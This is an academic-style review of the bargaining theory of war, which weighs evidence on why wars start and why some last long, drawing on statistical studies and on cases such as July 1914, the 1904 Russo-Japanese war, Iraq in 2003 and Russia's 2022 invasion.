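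A better test would follow each war as it happened. For *Learning from the Battlefield* (2016), Weisiger collected data on when each country suffered its battle deaths in every interstate war in the widely used Correlates of War dataset. The paper finds that settlement becomes more likely as the total amount of fighting grows, and that countries are more likely to make concessions when their battlefield results have got worse. A brief burst of intense fighting doesn't make settlement more likely.

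This is closer to what the theory describes, since leaders should give more weight to a long run of defeats than to one bad month. But a long run of defeats also uses up soldiers and money. A government that had always known its enemy's strength might still settle after two years because it was running short of both. Accumulated deaths therefore reflect exhaustion as well as what leaders have learned from the fighting, and the test can't fully separate the two.

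In *Explaining War Termination*, Chan looked for combinations of conditions that preceded a ceasefire. Nearly every quick ceasefire followed massive fighting at the start of the war, but such fighting often didn't lead to one. He takes this as support for the private-information explanation of war. The finding also suggests that some wars continue for a reason that battles don't remove.

Selection effects make the results for democracies especially hard to interpret. In Slantchev's data, wars started by democracies were expected to last less than half as long as others. If democracies choose wars they expect to win quickly, their long wars will mostly be the ones they misjudged. *Democratic victory and war duration* (2025) considers this selection effect and two contrasting mechanisms as possible explanations for why democracies seem less likely to win as wars go on.

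### Why a few wars last for years

Powell argued that private information explains long wars poorly. *Logics of War* (Weisiger 2013) gives the most detailed statistical answer. Half of the wars since the Napoleonic era ended within about four months. Only 10 percent both lasted more than a year and killed soldiers at a high rate, but those wars account for 86 percent of battle deaths.

Weisiger argues that these are mostly wars caused by commitment problems. Fighting corrects a mistaken estimate quite quickly, but it doesn't remove a fear of decline unless it changes the future balance of power. A declining state therefore needs a large victory, and will keep fighting for one even when it understands its opponent well.

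For each of the 103 wars in his sample, he measured how much the balance of power had changed in the ten years before the war, using an index of military size and spending, population, energy use and steel production. Suppose A was one and a half times as strong as B ten years before the war, and the two were equal when it began. The ratio fell by a third, so the shift is 0.33. The median shift is 0.24.

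The table compares wars after a small shift (10th percentile) with wars after a large one (90th percentile). The figures are predictions from his models, with factors such as terrain and relative strength held constant.

| Prediction | Small shift | Large shift |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | Under 2 months | About 6 months |
| Chance of lasting more than a year | About 6% | More than 33% |
| Chance of killing more than 100,000 soldiers | Under 1% | About 10% |
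| Chance of ending in conquest | Just over 5% | More than 50% |

After a large shift, the predicted chance that at least one side would use a risky strategy of rapid manoeuvre also rose from about 5 percent to about 35 percent. This is consistent with a state needing a decisive victory. It also matches Gartzke's prediction that wars over commitment problems would be fights to the finish, although he used that prediction to argue that such wars would rarely happen.

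Weisiger's results also help explain why the evidence on learning is mixed. Intense fighting should end a war quickly if the cause is private information, but not if it is a commitment problem. As time passes, intense wars caused by private information drop out of the data, while those caused by commitment problems remain. In a simple comparison, intense fighting could then appear to have no effect, or even to delay peace. In Weisiger's data, intensity has no clear effect on how soon wars reach a settlement. When he allows the effect to depend on the shift in power, intense wars settle sooner after a small shift and later after a large one. Neither estimate behind this result is significant at the usual 5 percent level, so it is suggestive at best.

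The link between power shifts and long wars is stronger. It holds for different measures of the shift, lists of wars and statistical methods, but it falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance without the control variables.

The larger problem is that the index measures past shifts in power, not the shifts that states expected. Britain had a preventive motive in the Crimean War because it feared what would happen if Russia took Constantinople, but the index shows little change before the war. The war between Vietnam and Cambodia scores high on the index, although Weisiger found no clear evidence that either side feared decline. The index also doesn't show which side was rising. A state that has lost strength may fear losing more, while a state that has gained a temporary advantage may fear losing it, as Iraq did when it attacked Iran in 1980. Either fear can count as a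 preventive motive, so almost any large shift fits the theory.

Weisiger says there is no other reason to expect worse wars after a large shift, but private information provides one. After a revolution or a purge of the officer corps, outsiders have had little chance to see how the new army fights, and both sides may badly misjudge it. This would help explain why these wars begin, but it explains less well why they so often end in conquest, since both sides should learn how well the army fights long before then.

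Mistakes about motives may also help explain some of the longest wars. Weisiger's main example is Paraguay, whose president, López, went to war with Brazil in 1864 because he feared that Brazil and Argentina were moving towards taking over his country. Brazil apparently had no such plan, and decided that López was an aggressor who would break any agreement. It refused to negotiate even when he showed willingness, and fought until its soldiers killed him in 1870. Brazil's distrust of López was a commitment problem in a sense, but in Fearon's model the two states understand each other's motives, and here neither did. Weisiger couldn't test this part of his argument statistically because there are too few wars in which one side refused to negotiate at all.

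### Leaders who can't afford to lose

The political scientist Hein Goemans offered another explanation for long wars, one that does not treat states as unitary actors. Some leaders fight on because they would lose their office, their freedom or their lives if defeated. Suppose a leader expects to go to prison after any defeat, large or small. For him, a peace that gives up one province is as bad as a collapse that loses three. He therefore has reason to fight on for a one-in-ten chance of victory, even if his country will probably lose two more provinces.

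If this is right, the length of a war is a poor measure of how fast leaders learn. A leader may know he is losing and respond by taking bigger risks, whereas in the usual account bad news brings a settlement closer. When peace comes, it may be because someone else has taken over. *Learning from the Battlefield* finds that new leaders with no political ties to the one who began the war are more likely to take power when the war is going badly, and more likely to end it. They may read the evidence more honestly, or they may just have less to fear from admitting defeat.

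Goemans expected leaders of partly democratic states to be especially reluctant to settle. Weisiger tested this with a model that allowed the effect of democracy to rise and fall instead of following a straight line. Among losing states, partial democracies fought for about as long as full autocracies, while full democracies settled sooner. This is evidence against Goemans's prediction, but weaker evidence against the general idea that leaders' expectations about their own fate affect when they settle, because a score for a country's institutions only roughly measures what a particular leader expects.

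Leaders may also be able to escape the blame. Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) found that wars ending in defeat were shorter when the losing leader replaced the foreign minister. They suggest that leaders can concede without catastrophic political losses by making a minister take responsibility. But they didn't test whether the leaders then avoided punishment. The replacement also may not have shortened the wars, because a leader who has already decided to make peace may appoint a new minister to negotiate it.

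### Which mechanism has better support?

The statistics support commitment problems more strongly than private information as an explanation for the longest and deadliest wars. Weisiger's results fit several separate predictions of the commitment-problem explanation, and the differences he finds are large. Private information is a more natural explanation for the 72 percent of wars that end within a year, since two sides that only misjudged each other should discover their mistake quickly. The evidence for it is weaker, because researchers have had to use how evenly matched the armies were, or how many people had died so far, instead of measuring what governments knew.

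Neither conclusion warrants more than moderate confidence. Slantchev's 104 wars and Weisiger's 103 are largely the same wars, so the two studies can't independently confirm each other. Both also start with states that are already fighting, so they are better evidence about why wars last than about why they begin. Bell and Johnson's evidence on the outbreak of war favours commitment problems, but it relies on a statistical model's predictions. Evidence of what leaders themselves expected, including in crises that ended peacefully, would test both mechanisms much better.

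## What archives show about how governments decide on war

Cables, minutes and diaries sometimes record what leaders expected, which statistics on past wars can't do. They also let historians check whether a government behaved like a unitary actor. Lopez and Johnson (2017) note in *The Determinants of War in International Relations* that researchers often treat a state as one actor for convenience, though some mean it as a claim about how states work. This simplification is harmless only if a real government bargains much as a single mind would.

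A government might not decide on war the way the bargaining model assumes, for three reasons. The people who decide on war may not suffer the losses it causes. The armed forces' routines and war plans may leave leaders fewer options than the model assumes. And subordinates may distort the information they pass to leaders. A rational model can accommodate some of these problems much more easily than others.

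### Leaders who don't pay for the war

Suppose A's leader gets a private benefit g from war, on top of what the state gets. This could be a longer stay in office, personal glory, or simply not having to bear the state's costs. The leader then prefers a deal to war only if

x > p − c_A + g.

B still prefers a deal as long as x < p + c_B, so there is no acceptable deal when

g > c_A + c_B.

The leader's private benefit therefore has to exceed the two countries' combined costs of war. A leader who escapes every cost of the war has g = c_A, which isn't enough, because B would still concede something to avoid its own costs. This is why the ruler in the 100-dollar example could still reach a deal despite bearing none of the costs of fighting. The common complaint that leaders send other people to die can explain why they demand more, but it doesn't by itself explain why they fight.

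The bargaining range is narrower still if neither leader bears any of the war's costs. A's leader then wants at least 50 dollars and B's leader will concede at most 50, so 50 is the only split both would accept. If either leader also benefits from the war, no split is acceptable to both.

In *Political Bias and War* (2007), Jackson and Morelli measure the problem differently. They divide the leader's share of the gains from war by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk, and call the result political bias. A general who would get a fifth of the spoils but owns a tenth of the country's wealth has a bias of 2. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs gains and losses as the whole country would. The figure can be below 1, for instance if a president expects to lose office after a defeat.

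In one example, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each of them 10, and the loser also hands over 40. Each country's expected gain from victory is 20, and its expected loss from the costs and the risk of defeat is 30, so an unbiased leader will pay up to 10 to avoid war. A leader with bias b counts the gain as 20b and will attack if b is above 1.5. This leader also multiplies the value of any payment by b, so the smallest payment that prevents war is 20 − 30/b.

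| Leader's bias | Smallest payment that buys peace | Result against an unbiased leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Peace without payment |
| 2 | 5 | Peace after a payment |
| 3 | 10 | Peace after a payment |
| 4 | 12.5 | War |

If both leaders have a bias of 3, both want to attack and no payment can stop them. Two unbiased leaders never fight if they can make payments and hold each other to their promises. Jackson and Morelli offer this as an explanation of why democracies so rarely fight each other. It works only to the extent that democratic leaders are less biased, and two democracies with sufficiently biased leaders could still go to war.

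If the countries can't enforce promises, a larger payment can fail to prevent a war that a smaller one would prevent. Suppose a leader with a bias of 4 faces an unbiased rival, and the winner of a war would take only a tenth of the loser's wealth. A payment of 8 that hardly changes the military balance would stop this leader from attacking, but if a payment of 10 raises his chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent, he takes the money and then attacks. Here the agency problem (the gap between the leader's interests and the country's) makes a commitment problem worse.

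Citizens may have good reason to choose a biased leader. In the example, a country whose leader has a bias of 3 collects 10 from an unbiased neighbour without a fight. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the winner would take 60 percent of the loser's wealth instead of 40. In that case the same leader would demand almost 17, the neighbour would refuse, and there would be a war. The citizens still do better on average with this leader, gaining 8, than with a leader whose bias is 2, who would always settle but bring in only 5.5. They accept a one-in-ten risk of war in return for better deals the rest of the time. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends the model to a leader who stays in power for a long time. It finds that war may then come only after a long delay, and that a country able to choose its leader will always choose one biased towards war.

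The bargaining model can accommodate all of this by using the leaders' costs and benefits in place of their countries', which leaves the form of the range unchanged. But it could then explain any war by assuming that the leader wanted it enough. Jackson and Morelli warn in their later survey that rationality becomes a tautology unless there is some natural way to say what the payoffs are. A historian who blames a war on a leader's private benefit should therefore find evidence of that benefit in records from before the war.

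The fact that leaders suffered little for starting a war explains less about why they started it than it seems to. In a roundtable on the Iraq War in the scholarly forum RJISSF, MacDonald writes that none of the officials who made the case for war suffered significant political or personal consequences. Even if they had expected this in 2003, war would still have been avoidable unless they also expected some further benefit or faced some other obstacle to a deal.

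### Routines and the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. It blockaded the island until the Soviet government agreed to remove them. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison explained the crisis in three ways: as the choices of two rational governments, as the output of large organisations following their standard procedures, and as the result of bargaining among officials who wanted different things.

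Some details fit the organisational explanation well. Soviet crews built the missile sites in the pattern they used at home and did little at first to hide them from the air, which helped American analysts recognise them. A single decision-maker who wanted to surprise the United States with finished missiles would hardly have chosen this, but crews used to building in the Soviet Union, where they had less need to hide, might well have done it out of habit.

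Allison's book became very influential, but in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) complained that scholars had paid surprisingly little attention to the internal logic of his models. They concluded that all three needed to be substantially reformulated.

Following a routine can be rational. Nobody can work out from scratch, in the middle of a crisis, how to move tens of thousands of soldiers across an ocean. A government may sensibly adopt a procedure that works well in most cases and badly in a few, and a historian who looks only at one of the bad cases will think the procedure was foolish. The evidence against the rational model would be stronger if a government knew its procedure was unsuitable, could easily have changed it, and still kept it.

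Bargaining among officials can be a more serious problem for the bargaining model. Suppose three factions in a cabinet have equal votes and must choose whether to settle, threaten or attack.

| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doves | Settle | Threaten | Attack |
| Moderates | Threaten | Attack | Settle |
| Hawks | Attack | Settle | Threaten |

Suppose a majority of country A's cabinet prefers settling to threatening, a different majority prefers threatening to attacking, and a third majority prefers attacking to settling. Each member is rational, but the cabinet's preferences form a cycle, so its decision depends on which vote it takes last. Jackson and Morelli point out that a country like this may be difficult or impossible to bargain with. The bargaining range requires a lowest offer that A would accept, and this cabinet doesn't have one. How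 often real governments are in this position is a separate question. President Kennedy consulted a committee throughout the Cuban missile crisis but made the final decisions himself, so the American government could have consistent preferences even though its officials disagreed.

### Acts that nobody ordered

On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing its pilot. The same day, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace on a flight from Alaska, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. Neither government had chosen to escalate, but each had reason to wonder whether the other had. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) studies accidents and near-accidents involving American nuclear forces.

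These incidents contradict the assumption that a state fully controls its forces. A rational opponent can allow for such accidents if it knows how common they are. Suppose Kennedy had thought there was a 20 percent chance that the Soviet government was ready for war. Suppose also that a government ready for war would shoot down a spy plane half the time, while the forces of a government that wanted peace would do so by mistake 5 percent of the time. After the attack, Kennedy should have raised his estimate to about 71 percent. If such mistakes happened 25 percent of the time, he should have raised it only to 33 percent.

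Loose control is therefore most dangerous when the other side overestimates how tight it is. Kennedy decided not to retaliate immediately, which gave both governments time to settle. But, as in Payne's simulated crises, a government that has briefly lost control may find that hard to prove.

### July 1914, read as bargaining

Historians have a very large number of documents from the weeks before the First World War. A Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June 1914. Austria-Hungary decided to crush Serbia, with secret support from Germany, while Russia backed Serbia. By 4 August, France and Britain were in the war too.

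Fearon asks why German leaders didn't find out what Russia and Britain would do. In a sense they did. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia wouldn't tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. But the German foreign secretary, Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia would have had reason to make threats whether or not it meant to fight, so Berlin could learn very little from the warning.

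The same thing happened with Britain. When the ambassador in London began to report on 26 July that Britain might join France and Russia, the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, talked to his assistant about bluffs and counterbluffs. He worried that France and Britain might promise to support Russia without really believing that German mobilisation would mean war.

Bethmann was also hiding the extent of German support for Austria. If it came out, Germany would look like the aggressor, which would hurt him with the Social Democrats at home, whose support he needed, and turn British opinion further against Germany. He therefore avoided asking Britain pointed questions about what it would do, and pretended to go along with British proposals for a peace conference. Fearon thinks this may be why the British foreign secretary, Grey, didn't see the need for a stronger warning until about 29 July.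 By then, Austria and Germany would have found it much harder to back down.

Fear of Russian growth made German leaders more willing to take these risks. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which Austrian and German leaders thought might break up Austria-Hungary from within. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in exchange for peace, but it would have had good reason to break that promise once it was stronger. Fearon suggests that such a deal was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing.

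He doesn't think this fear caused the war by itself. At the start of the crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would let Austria have its way. Leaders determined to fight Russia before it became stronger would not have wanted that outcome.

This reading is persuasive and follows the documents closely, but it doesn't quite treat states as unitary actors. Bethmann hid the truth partly because of a party in his own country, the Social Democrats, and partly because of a third state, Britain, which had not yet decided what to do. Without the Social Democrats and British opinion to consider, he would have had much less reason to mislead Grey.

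### July 1914, read as organisation

The other reading starts from Germany's war plans, which assumed a war against France and Russia at the same time. Under the Schlieffen Plan, the German General Staff intended to defeat France quickly, by attacking through Belgium, while Russia was still assembling its army. Van Evera (1984) argues that a belief in the advantage of attacking guided the plan's design. Once Russia started to mobilise, each day Germany waited left it less time to defeat France before the Russian army was ready.

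Germany, unlike other countries, could not mobilise and then wait, because its mobilisation meant invading its neighbours. Bethmann's private remark about bluffs is evidence for this reading as well as for Fearon's, since he was worried that the other governments didn't understand how the German army worked.

In 1914, leaders who wanted something less than a general war found that their armies had no good way to carry it out. The tsar hoped to mobilise only against Austria. His generals objected that a partial mobilisation would disrupt a later general one, and on 30 July he approved general mobilisation. On 1 August the German emperor, Wilhelm II, briefly believed that Britain might keep France out of the war. He asked Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, to send the whole army east against Russia, but Moltke told him it couldn't be done.

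Military staffs revised their war plans all the time. France went to war with its seventeenth plan, and Russia with a modified version of its mobilisation schedule number 19. Germany had kept a separate plan for a war in the east until 1913, when the General Staff stopped updating it. The emperor therefore lacked that option in August 1914. The constraint was real during the crisis, but it resulted from a recent decision by his own army.

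### Can one model hold both readings?

A rational model can accommodate the plans. They increased the advantage of striking first, or at least of not striking late, and Fearon accepts that this left fewer deals that could hold.

The plans also changed what mobilising signalled. In the earlier example, mobilising carried a one-in-ten risk of war, so a state could use it to show resolve. If the rival's plan makes war almost certain, mobilising no longer works as a signal, and a state that knows this will mobilise only if it is ready for war. The German plan was therefore private information. Unlike most secrets, it was one Germany had reason to share, because Russia would have been more careful if it had believed it. But a bluffing government would also say "if you mobilise, we will have to attack", so Russia would have had reason to doubt the warning.

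The emperor's conversation with Moltke is much harder to fit into the model. The model assumes that a state knows which moves are available to it, but the emperor tried to make a move and discovered that his army couldn't carry it out. We could treat the emperor and the army as separate players, each with private information about its own abilities, but then the state would no longer be the unit that bargains.

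According to Fearon, worries about striking first appeared quite late in the crisis, and until the end they competed with the political disadvantages of doing so. Mobilisation schedules therefore can't explain why Germany encouraged Austria in early July. They better explain why there was so little room for diplomacy in the last days of the month. The Strategy Bridge's *A Re-Examination of the Schlieffen Plan*, a review of recent scholarship, also gives several explanations, listing fear of the future, organisational politics, incoherent planning and the planners' biases among the main causes of Germany's decision.

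### Russia and Japan in 1904

Disagreement about resolve played a large part in the crisis of July 1914. Fearon uses the 1904 war between Russia and Japan as his example of disagreement about strength. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. When Japan's leaders decided on war on 4 February, their own chief of staff gave them a fifty-fifty chance of winning, and only if they attacked immediately.

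If we take Russia's confidence to mean a 90 percent chance of victory, the two estimates add up to 140 percent. By the earlier formula, that leaves no bargaining range unless the combined costs of war exceed 40 percent of the value of what is in dispute. Japan made repeated offers over Korea and Manchuria in 1903. The tsar didn't want a war in Asia, which he and his advisers saw as a costly distraction, but he made no real concessions because he thought the weaker side would have to settle for less.

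Japan had better information than Russia. Its intelligence service knew the Russian forces in the region well, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform had improved their own largely untested army. Sharing this knowledge wouldn't have helped, because Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of their troops, and Japan couldn't safely reveal its plan of attack. Britain, Japan's new ally, understood Japanese strength better than other European powers did, which suggests that access to information mattered.

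Yet the Russians also had evidence that they failed to use. A much weaker state doesn't usually prepare to attack a stronger one, so Japan's refusal to give way should have made them wonder whether Japan was weak. Fearon knew of no clear example of leaders reasoning this way. He hadn't searched systematically, and officers may record their estimates of victory in staff papers that diplomatic historians seldom read. Still, the lack of examples is awkward for a theory in which rational leaders learn from each other's behaviour. Many Russians looked down on the Japanese army, and contempt would explain their failure to learn at least as well as Japanese secrecy does.

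### Bad news on its way up

Leaders usually judge an enemy from reports by officials, who may exaggerate a threat to get a bigger budget or hide problems to keep their jobs. These distortions wouldn't necessarily fool a rational leader.

Suppose an intelligence service knows whether a rival is building a dangerous weapon, but wants a war regardless. It will report that the rival is building one either way. A leader who put the chance at 40 percent before reading the report, and who understands what the service wants, should not change that estimate. The report is cheap talk, like a rival's boast. In 1982, the economists Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that when nobody can check what an adviser says, less information gets through the further the adviser's interests are from the leader's.

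Distorted reporting can therefore leave a rational leader ignorant, and ignorance can lead to war through the risk-return trade-off. But distorted reporting can't make a rational leader wrong on average. That would require the leader to take the report at face value and go from 40 percent to something like certainty. A rational leader who is unsure what the advisers want may still believe a dishonest one on a particular occasion. However, if governments are consistently too confident because their officials tell them what they want to hear, the rational model can't explain this by adding the officials as players.

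### Iraq in 2003

The Iraq War is a good test because scholars have argued about it in exactly these terms. Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, gives the model credit for treating the war as a strategic interaction. He thinks there was a real commitment problem, since Iraq couldn't convincingly promise not to develop weapons of mass destruction later. But he concludes that the theory is inadequate as an explanation, for several reasons:

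- The Bush administration believed from the start that Saddam Hussein was uniquely evil, which made the commitment problem impossible to solve.
- Saddam had several audiences, and couldn't send an accurate signal to all of them.
- Both governments deluded themselves, so their mistakes weren't caused mainly by secrets the other side was keeping.
- The theory leaves out domestic interest groups, and the costs of governing a country after defeating it.

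These objections aren't equally serious. Models of signalling to several audiences, such as Trager's, now cover much of the second objection. The bargaining model can represent domestic interest groups as political bias.

It is also easy to add the costs of governing to the model. The basic version ends when one side wins, as if the losers would then obey. Suppose the United States had a 95 percent chance of victory, war would cost it a tenth of the prize, and resistance to the occupation would use up half the value of winning. If American leaders ignored the occupation, war would seem worth 0.85 to them instead of 0.375. This error is huge, but it doesn't close the bargaining range, because Saddam would still have preferred giving up more than 0.85 to fighting and probably losing everything. Underestimating the occupation could make the United States demand far more, but to explain why it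 would accept no deal, we also need American leaders to have believed that Saddam would break any deal he made.

Before the Iraq War, the Bush administration argued that an occupation would be short and cheap. On one view, President Bush disliked nation-building so much that the administration did not consider the postwar period when deciding on war. A commentary in the Washington Monthly argues instead that occupying Iraq and making it democratic was part of the plan from the start. If so, the administration accepted the cost of an occupation but misjudged how large it would be.

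The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro think the Iraq War can fit a fully rational model. In their account, a weapons programme changes the balance of power only after a delay. The United States couldn't be sure whether Iraq had such a programme, so it attacked while it could still prevent the shift. In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, a reply to Lake, Debs and Monteiro say they share many of his views but still differ with him on how much of the war their theory explains and what "rational" should mean.

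The rational model requires American officials to have been uncertain whether Iraq was developing these weapons. If nearly everyone in the administration was sure that it was, as Lake maintains, they were acting on a false belief rather than taking a calculated risk, and the origin of that belief needs explaining. Other scholars doubt that the weapons were the real motive, because much of the evidence that they were consists of public statements from when the administration was trying to win support for the war.

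Historians know more about the Iraqi side than they usually do about a dictatorship, because the United States captured many documents and recordings of Saddam's meetings. These suggest that he had fairly coherent goals but tended to ignore unwelcome facts. His goals also gave him a difficult choice. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that revealing more about Iraq's past weapons programmes would have made other countries less likely to lift their sanctions, but that they wouldn't have lifted them while Iraq kept denying everything.

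A rational government could face that dilemma. But Braut-Hegghammer also finds that principal-agent problems throughout the regime made it harder to resolve. In a principal-agent problem, the person giving orders can't be sure that subordinates will carry them out or report honestly. When a state signals by revealing information to its rival, the model assumes that the leader has the information and can make officials hand it over. If Saddam couldn't rely on that, even a sincere decision to cooperate might have produced incomplete and suspicious-looking answers.

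Lake called for a new behavioural theory of war that would start from how people actually form beliefs. But fifteen years later, *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan 2025) still describes war as a failure of bargaining, in contrast to an older, more intuitive view in which states simply seek victory. His criticism of the Iraq case is best read as an objection to the model's assumption that beliefs are rational, not to its claim that a deal was possible.

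### Russia's decision in 2022

The Russian archives on the decision to invade Ukraine are closed, so any account of it is much less certain than an account of 1914. On 21 February 2022, three days before the invasion, President Putin questioned his Security Council on television about whether to recognise two breakaway regions of Ukraine as independent states. When the head of foreign intelligence hesitated, Putin told him to speak plainly. Officials who expect that treatment have little reason to volunteer doubts. But this was a performance for the public, and officials may have spoken differently to him in private.

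Russian forces advanced on Kyiv and withdrew from the area about five weeks later. Putin may have received flattering reports about how little Ukraine would resist. He may also have received accurate reports and invaded anyway. He might have feared that Ukraine was moving permanently out of Russia's reach, which would be a commitment problem in the bargaining model, or expected to suffer little from the war himself, which would be an agency problem.

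Western ignorance of Russian preparations is a less likely explanation, since the United States publicly warned of an invasion for weeks beforehand. The most useful document would be a prewar Russian estimate of Ukrainian resistance, together with the version that reached Putin. If the two differed, historians could ask whether he had reason to distrust what he read. If both were equally optimistic, the mistake began at a lower level, among the officials responsible for assessing Ukrainian resistance.

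## What studies of combat show about predicting victory

An honest general staff that reports to an attentive leader can still be badly wrong about how a war will go. Clausewitz blamed friction, his word for the accidents, errors, fatigue and confusion that separate real war from war on paper. In *On War* he describes a traveller who expects to finish a day's journey in a few easy hours, then finds bad roads, darkness and no fresh horses. War is harder still, because any of an army's many members can cause a delay.

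An army can be good at every individual task and still miss its objective, because small chances of failure add up. If an attack depends on 20 steps, and each has a 95 percent chance of going right, the chance that all of them do is only 36 percent. Real operations are less fragile than this because officers can often work around a failed step.

### Chance and disagreement

Chance alone doesn't undermine the bargaining model, which already treats war as a gamble that A wins with probability p. Bad weather or a lost message may decide a war, but both sides can allow for that when they estimate p.

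If both sides dislike risk, a deal is easier to reach when the outcome of fighting varies more. The two people who value money by its square root and can fight over $100 for free would each settle for $25 when the winner takes it all. If the winner got $60 and the loser $40, fighting would be worth about as much to each as a certain $49.50, so both would accept only an almost equal split. Fearon writes that both the costs and the risks of fighting open up a wedge of possible deals.

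When informed people study the same evidence and reach different values of p, their disagreement can prevent a peaceful deal. Suppose A puts p, its chance of winning, at 0.7, B puts it at 0.4, and each would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. A will accept no less than 0.6 of the prize. B thinks its own chance is 0.6, so it values fighting at 0.5 and will concede at most 0.5, which leaves no deal that both will accept. If p is really 0.55, any split that gives A between 0.45 and 0.65 would be better for both than war, but neither knows that.

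Two sides can avoid war without agreeing completely on who would win. With costs of 0.1 each, a deal exists whenever their estimates of A's chance of winning are less than 0.2 apart. Luck that both sides recognise can help, because it brings their estimates closer together. Suppose A starts with an estimate of 0.7 and B with 0.4, and both then accept that there is a 40 percent chance that the weather will turn the war into a coin toss. A's estimate falls to 0.62 and B's rises to 0.44. A now wants at least 0.52 and B will concede up to 0.54, so they can settle.

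When two sides expect different amounts of friction, their estimates of who will win diverge. Suppose the war depends on an attack by A in which all 20 steps must work. If A's staff thinks each step has a 97 percent chance of working, it should give the attack a 54 percent chance of success. If B's staff puts each step at 93 percent, it should give the attack only a 23 percent chance. They differ by four points about each step but by 31 points about the attack, which is enough to rule out a deal at these costs. Peacetime exercises may not resolve the disagreement. If troops practise one step 100 times and succeed 95 times, the result is consistent with either estimate.

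### Must rational people agree?

Theory gives a strong reason to doubt that both staffs could be fully rational. According to Harsanyi's principle, which Fearon adopts, rational people with the same information hold the same beliefs. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann showed that even different information can't always sustain a disagreement. Suppose two people start with the same beliefs and then learn different things. If each knows the other's estimate and knows that the other is rational, and each knows that the other knows this, and so on, their estimates must be the same. B can infer from A's 0.7 that A has seen something encouraging, and A can infer from B's 0.4 that B has seen something discouraging, so both have to adjust. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose concluded that rational states can't agree to disagree about who would win a war.

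On this view, any disagreement about p comes either from private information or from bounded rationality, which Fearon leaves out of his theory. He notes that economists who study lawsuits first explained costly trials by the two sides' different expectations about the verdict, and later traced those expectations to private information about the strength of each side's case.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War?* (2000), a response to Fearon, the political scientist Jonathan Kirshner argued that experts with the same facts routinely disagree, as sports forecasters do. Few people would conclude from their disagreement that the forecasters are irrational or hiding something.

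Such a disagreement can arise when people choose different patterns in the same evidence. Suppose both staffs have studied the same ten wars. The side with better artillery won seven of them, and the side with the larger army won six. A has better artillery, and B has the larger army. A's staff thinks artillery matters most and puts A's chance of winning at 0.7. B's staff thinks army size matters most and puts A's chance at 0.4.

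How much weight each staff gives the two patterns depends on what it believed before it studied the wars, though a defender of Harsanyi could reply that there is one right way to combine them. Aumann's proof assumes that the staffs' earlier beliefs were the same but doesn't explain why they should be. Kirshner seems right that two careful people could start with different beliefs, and ten wars are too few to bring them to agreement.

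Japan's decision for war in 1904 offers a little historical support. According to Fearon, estimates varied within the Japanese leadership, and only junior officers seem to have been highly confident of victory. The navy asked for two more weeks to even the odds at sea. Those making the estimates were all on the same side and had little reason to deceive each other about Japan's chances, but this isn't a clean test, because people in different posts may have seen different reports.

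The comparison with sport probably understates how much governments will disagree. Sports forecasters see hundreds of results a year under fixed rules, so they can learn which methods work. A general staff may see only one comparable war in a generation. But a government that misjudges a war may lose everything, so it has more reason than a sports forecaster to ask why its rival disagrees.

If Kirshner is right, two states that share all their evidence and would keep their promises can still fight because they find no deal that both prefer to war. Fearon's list of rationalist explanations would then be incomplete, and helping states share information would do less for peace than his account implies.

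The rest of the theory would still hold. Disagreement prevents a deal only when both sides are optimistic. If A put its own chance of winning at 0.4 and B put A's chance at 0.7, A would accept anything above 0.3 and B would concede up to 0.8, a much wider range than if they agreed. Honest disagreement would then be a cause of war alongside private information and commitment problems.

Some of this argument is about what counts as rational. Lindley and Schildkraut sort theories of war by whether they assume rationality, and they group optimistic miscalculation with psychology and bureaucratic politics. For predicting a war, that label matters less than how often governments disagree by enough to prevent a deal.

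Kirshner later broadened his complaint in *The Economic Sins of Modern IR Theory and the Classical Realist Alternative* (2015), which criticises economics-inspired theories for valuing prediction above explanation. Kirshner (2023) also opposes modelling states as identical except for their relative capabilities. Scholars can test part of that objection by checking how well capabilities predict who wins.

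### What counts of soldiers and steel leave out

Most statistical studies of war measure strength with an index like the one Weisiger used. The index combines a country's shares of the world's military, industrial and population totals, according to *The Balance of Power and War*, an online chapter on conflict data. Researchers compare two countries' scores to get a capability ratio, which they often use as a proxy for p.

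Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that this ratio is barely better than random guessing at predicting how military disputes between states end. They then replaced the fixed formula for adding up its components with machine learning, in which software learned from the outcomes of past disputes how to combine the same components. The resulting measure was an order of magnitude better at predicting outcomes.

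That is a large improvement, but from a very low starting point. For example, if the capability ratio removed 1 percent of the error in a random guess, a measure ten times better would remove only 10 percent. So the study shows that researchers had been using their data badly, but the data may still be unable to predict most outcomes.

The result is also weaker evidence about wars than it seems, because military disputes include threats and shows of force, and many end without either side giving way. Like lists of wars, the data also omit cases in which a state gives way early because it would obviously lose. Power can therefore strongly affect bargaining and still predict little about the disputes that remain in the data.

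States that start disputes appear to have some idea of their chances, since studies have repeatedly found that they are disproportionately likely to win. *Resolve, Capabilities, and the Outcomes of Interstate Disputes, 1816-1976* (Maoz 1983) compared two explanations for this finding, one based on strength and the other on motivation. If motivation matters, a measure that counts only soldiers and factories leaves out part of what decides a dispute, and a government may know its own motivation much better than its rival does.

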